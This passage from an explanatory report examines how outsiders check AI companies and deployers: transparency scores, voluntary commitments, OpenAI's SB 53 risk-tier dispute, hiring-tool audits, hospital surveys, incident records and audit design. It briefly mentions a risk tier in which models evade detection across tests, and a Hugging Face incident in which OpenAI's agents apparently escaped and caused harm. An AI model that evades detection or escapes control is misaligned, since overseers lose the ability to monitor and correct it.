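| Independent audits | Internal records, staff and sometimes the system itself | Anything outside the agreed scope |

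### Scoring what companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its main model. In the 2025 edition, 34 points cover the resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed on 89 per cent of the items. The companies could then correct or add to the record, and their changes raised the average score by almost ten points.

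Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies, which averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Averages also varied widely by topic:

| Topic | Average share of available points |
|---|---|
| Size and make-up of the training data | 15% |
| How much and for what people use the model | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and water used in training | 26% |
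| Who uses the model, and with what effect | 29% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% |
| Release and updates | 69% |

The monitoring score covers seven items, including a process for reporting flaws, a safe harbour and the disclosure of security incidents. Four companies earned none of those points. Every company published a change log, but none disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data.

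Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average company score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The two averages are not directly comparable, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the researchers altered the rest, often to make them stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, at between 14 and 32 points. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

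Answers to the unchanged questions are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 Labs said its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). In 2025 neither company disclosed the same information about its newer model.

A company's score also depends on who wrote its report. The seven companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points, against 25 for the six whose reports the researchers compiled. Companies can include information in their reports that outsiders could not find, but those that volunteer may also be more open to begin with. Wan and colleagues tested this with six items that always leave a public trace, such as published code or terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of those six points and the others 3.5, so greater openness probably explains part of the gap.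 The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent in a year, so future averages may depend heavily on who takes part.

Outsiders can now do more of this searching themselves. The researchers built an AI agent to look for disclosures by the six companies that had not written reports. On average, it found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on eight. Experts still had to discard results that only looked relevant.

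Companies earn points on the Index for disclosure, whatever the content, so one that published alarming results from a risk test would earn the same point as one that published reassuring results. Companies can also learn the format of the answers. Almost every answer from IBM followed the layout of the researchers' samples. IBM's score still reflects unusual openness, because it was the only company to give outsiders such as auditors access to its training data, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). But the score doesn't show whether IBM's models are safer than other companies' models.

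The 2025 edition still appears to be the latest, so the most recent scores predate California's SB 53. The researchers expected the EU's new rule on training-data summaries to raise scores in 2026.

### Comparing promises with conduct

Outsiders can judge a company by the standards it promised to meet. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangers, protecting unreleased model weights and rewarding people who report flaws. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. They then searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them.

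The companies averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed about a year after the others. A zero on an item meant that the researchers had found too little public evidence, not that the company had broken its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly.

That distinction matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The study reports an average of 17 per cent in its abstract and 22.9 per cent in its main text, but only the lower figure matches the individual companies' scores. A company may have good reason to keep its defences secret, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, so companies can describe some of their security measures publicly. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclosed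 how they protect their weights from theft, partly in response to requests made for the Index.

High scores can mislead too. The companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated audio and images, but those that made no such products received full marks automatically. The eight that made them averaged 84 per cent. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited any constructive step because the commitment did not define protection.

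Vague wording also made the scoring less reliable. The two scorers initially agreed on 76 per cent of items, well below the 89 per cent for the Index. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months. Such reports could also help show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company may have promised to do what it was already doing.

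### The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. In September 2026, The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking this law at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) describes the accusation and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

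The dispute concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet the law's requirements. It covers the dangers of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each except manipulation, it describes three tiers of increasing capability. At the second tier for loss of control, for example, a model can reliably avoid detection across a variety of tests.

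OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards gave a tier for any of the four dangers. The cards instead used an older set of rules, the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks. According to the Midas Project, those rules include no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face incident had just brought to attention.

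OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

The framework's wording partly supports OpenAI's defence. OpenAI undertakes to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. But it also states that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting any remaining risk, which implies that it should have considered them for every release, whether or not it published them. Outsiders cannot tell from the system cards whether OpenAI skipped this review or did it without publishing the results. Skipping it would be the more serious failure, because nobody would have done the assessment the framework describes.

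OpenAI had already faced a similar accusation in February, over safeguards for its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. It said the Midas Project had misread the Preparedness Framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that companies write the standards they are judged by. SB 53 makes that problem worse in one respect, because a company that promises little, or promises vaguely, is harder to catch in a breach. The law's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for a company of OpenAI's size.

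There appears to have been no public ruling on the risk tiers by early December 2026, but California has acted against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, describes a formal demand for information in late September and reports that the state is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with its laws more broadly. The state sued in November. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

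These are allegations, and a judgment on them might not settle the question of the tiers. But a state can subpoena internal assessments, which the Midas Project has no power to demand. A watchdog can find gaps by reading public documents, but legal powers are often needed to find out why they exist.

### Visiting the job page and asking the hospital

Field checks look at what deployers do. New York City has had a law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, in force since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

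impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the group selected most often.

If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates the way a job applicant would. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

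The 18 audit reports found among the 391 employers do not show how many broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools are covered and need not publish that decision. Compliance would be 90 per cent if 20 of the employers used covered tools, but 9 per cent if 200 did. The researchers call this "null compliance", because a missing report could mean that an employer broke the law, used a tool outside the law or used no tool at all.

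The same discretion could distort the published results. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by this measure, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the city agency enforcing the law relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the law's first two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they do not know exists, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right agency. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies, so a low number of violations may reflect how thoroughly companies were checked.

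Both checks would have been more informative if every employer had to file a short declaration stating whether it uses such a tool and, if it considers the tool exempt, why. A researcher could then count missing audits against a known total.

Surveys can reach far more deployers than investigators can visit. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association:

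| Hospitals that | Share of those using predictive models | Approximate share of all hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Used predictive models | 100% | 65% |
| Tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data | 61% | 40% |
| Tested them for bias on their own patients' data | 44% | 29% |

Most hospitals that used predictive models got them from their health-records supplier, as with the Epic sepsis model. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to test them, so patients at poorer hospitals may be more exposed to a model that works badly for them.

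The hospitals reported on themselves and did not have to show their results. A hospital could answer yes whether it had checked 50 patients' records or run a year-long study, so the true share with useful local evidence is probably lower than 61 per cent. Researchers could get a better estimate by asking a random sample of the hospitals that answered yes for their latest test report. The figures are three years old, and hospitals may test more or less often now.

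### Matching known incidents to legal duties

Another way to check deployers is to examine failures for signs that anyone was monitoring. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) did this in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, beginning with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removed cases such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes, which left 480.

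Software then searched the reports and other data on each incident for signs that someone had met duties in the EU's AI Act, the GDPR and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American guide. For example, it counted words such as "recall" or "suspension" as evidence that someone had withdrawn the system. It classed each duty as met, partly met, not met or impossible to judge.

| Duty | Result |
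|---|---|
| AI Act: monitoring after release | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| AI Act: reporting serious incidents | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents to which it applied |
| GDPR: duties as a whole | Too little evidence to judge in 92.2% of 219 incidents |
| GDPR: assessing the effects on privacy before use | Evidence in 0.4% of incidents |
| NIST: withdrawing a faulty system | Some recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of incidents |

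The study calls the 77.1 per cent "non-compliant", which goes too far. The AI Act's monitoring duty for high-risk systems does not begin until December 2027, so no provider could have broken it in these cases. News reports also rarely describe a company's internal checks. A hospital might measure its risk score every week without a journalist mentioning it. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing documents can reflect limited reporting as well as a real failure. They have not compared the software's classifications with expert judgements.

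Organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. In 87.5 per cent of those cases, the software classed the AI Act's monitoring duty as fully or partly met, against 5.3 per cent of the cases that outsiders found. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the software used how each incident was discovered as one of its signs of monitoring.

The database also misses most of the successes. Suppose monitored and unmonitored systems each develop 100 faults:

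| | Monitored systems | Unmonitored systems |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 100 | 100 |
| Repaired before anyone outside notices | 90 | 40 |
| Public incidents | 10 | 60 |

Unmonitored systems would account for 86 per cent of the public incidents, although half of all the faults occurred in monitored ones. Someone who looked only at the incidents would conclude that monitoring was much rarer than it is. Monitoring works very well in this example, but nobody could prove this from the incident records alone, because they leave out the 90 faults that staff repaired quietly.

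The safest finding is that outsiders revealed 95 per cent of these public failures. That supports keeping channels open for users, journalists and researchers, even where a company monitors its own systems well. Once the AI Act's duties apply, investigators could run a much better test by requesting the monitoring records for a random sample of systems, including ones with no known incident.

### Independent audits

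Auditors can examine a system much more closely than any of these methods allows, and American governments have begun to require or promote audits. According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

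That second deadline is voluntary and comes very soon. Companies are supposed to choose auditors a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. An early start might help the auditors learn how each company works, but it also lets a company agree a narrow audit scope before it knows what the standards will be.

California may go further. In November the Governor recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during a model's training, development and deployment. Testing before deployment matters because the models in the Hugging Face incident caused harm during an internal test. The state has already passed two laws that could support such a system. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence,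 transparency and integrity.

What an audit can establish depends on access:

| Access | What an auditor can check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and interviews | Whether procedures exist and staff know them | Whether the records are accurate |
| The released product | How it answers test questions | Internal models, and behaviour without the usual filters |
| Internal systems and logs | Whether alarms worked and how staff responded | Periods, teams or questions outside the agreed scope |

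Outsiders need to know an audit's scope to interpret its result. For example, METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to examine OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident, so their report could not clear the company's management of blame. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor asked to see and did not get.

The auditor should also choose the sample. Suppose a company has 1,000 records of reported flaws and mishandled 50 of them. An auditor who draws 60 records at random has at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a mishandled one:

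1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If the company picks the 60 records, the chance may be zero. An auditor also needs a complete list to draw from, since a company could leave the worst cases off the list.

Money creates a less visible problem. The company usually pays, which is fair because it profits from the system, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be gentle. There are other ways to arrange it:

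| Arrangement | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses and pays | Quick to set up, and the company may share more | It can replace a strict auditor |
| The regulator assigns an auditor, and the company pays a fixed fee | A bad report does not cost the auditor future work | It needs a capable regulator and enough qualified auditors |
| The government carries out the audit | The auditor has no commercial tie to the company | Budgets are limited, and expert staff are hard to recruit |

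Having a regulator assign the auditor looks like the best of these options for the largest developers, because they can afford the fee and a mistake could affect millions of people. It would be excessive for a small firm that sells scheduling software. California's register could make assignment practical by listing qualified auditors, but a register alone would still leave the choice of auditor with the company.

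Payment is only one threat to an auditor's independence. A firm that helped write a company's safety procedures should not audit them a year later, and an auditor who cannot publish without the company's permission can do little for the public. Specialists in frontier models are scarce, and many have worked for the companies they would examine. Banning everyone with such experience would leave few competent auditors. A more realistic rule would require auditors to disclose past employment and investments, and bar them from auditing their own work.

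### A checklist for judging one deployment

Someone who wants to judge a particular system can combine these methods. The order below matters, because a good test result is worth little if it belongs to a different version:

1. Identify the provider, the exact version and settings, and the decision that the system affects.
2. Check that the people affected know about it, and try the route for challenging a result.
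3. Find the published test and compare its version, setting and population with this deployment.
4. Find out who ran the test, what they could see, who chose them and who paid.
5. Ask for recent monitoring results, the thresholds and what staff did when a result crossed one.
6. Follow one reported flaw or incident from the first report to the repair.
7. List what nobody would show, and decide which uses the remaining evidence supports.

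Suppose a trade union applies the list to a retail chain whose software scores job applications and sends the highest-scoring ones to managers. The chain tells the union that it uses version 5.1. Its job advertisements mention the software, but emails to the address for appeals bounce. The chain could fix the address in a day, but until it does, rejected applicants can't challenge their scores.

The provider's website carries an audit with an impact ratio of 0.90 for women, which looks reassuring. However, the auditor tested version 4.8 on combined data from 40 employers. The provider chose and paid the auditor and supplied the data in a spreadsheet, so the auditor could not check whether any applicants were missing. The union therefore asks the chain for its own results from the past year:

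| | Applicants | Forwarded to a manager | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,200 | 600 | 50% |
| Women | 800 | 300 | 37.5% |

The impact ratio is 0.375 / 0.50 = 0.75. The gap is 12.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 17 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The figures do not prove discrimination, because the men and women who applied may have had different experience. But the chain had never calculated them and had no threshold for investigating them.

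The flaw reports contain a possible cause of the gap. In March an applicant complained that the software ignored part-time work, which is more common among women. The provider corrected this in version 5.2, but the chain never installed that version. The chain will not let the union see individual applicants' scores, even without names, so the union cannot test whether the fault explains the gap.

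The union now has enough evidence to object to the automatic cut-off, but not to say the software can never be used. It asks the chain to have staff read every rejected application until version 5.2 is in place and someone has tested it on the chain's own applicants. It also asks for the selection rates every three months and a working appeals address.
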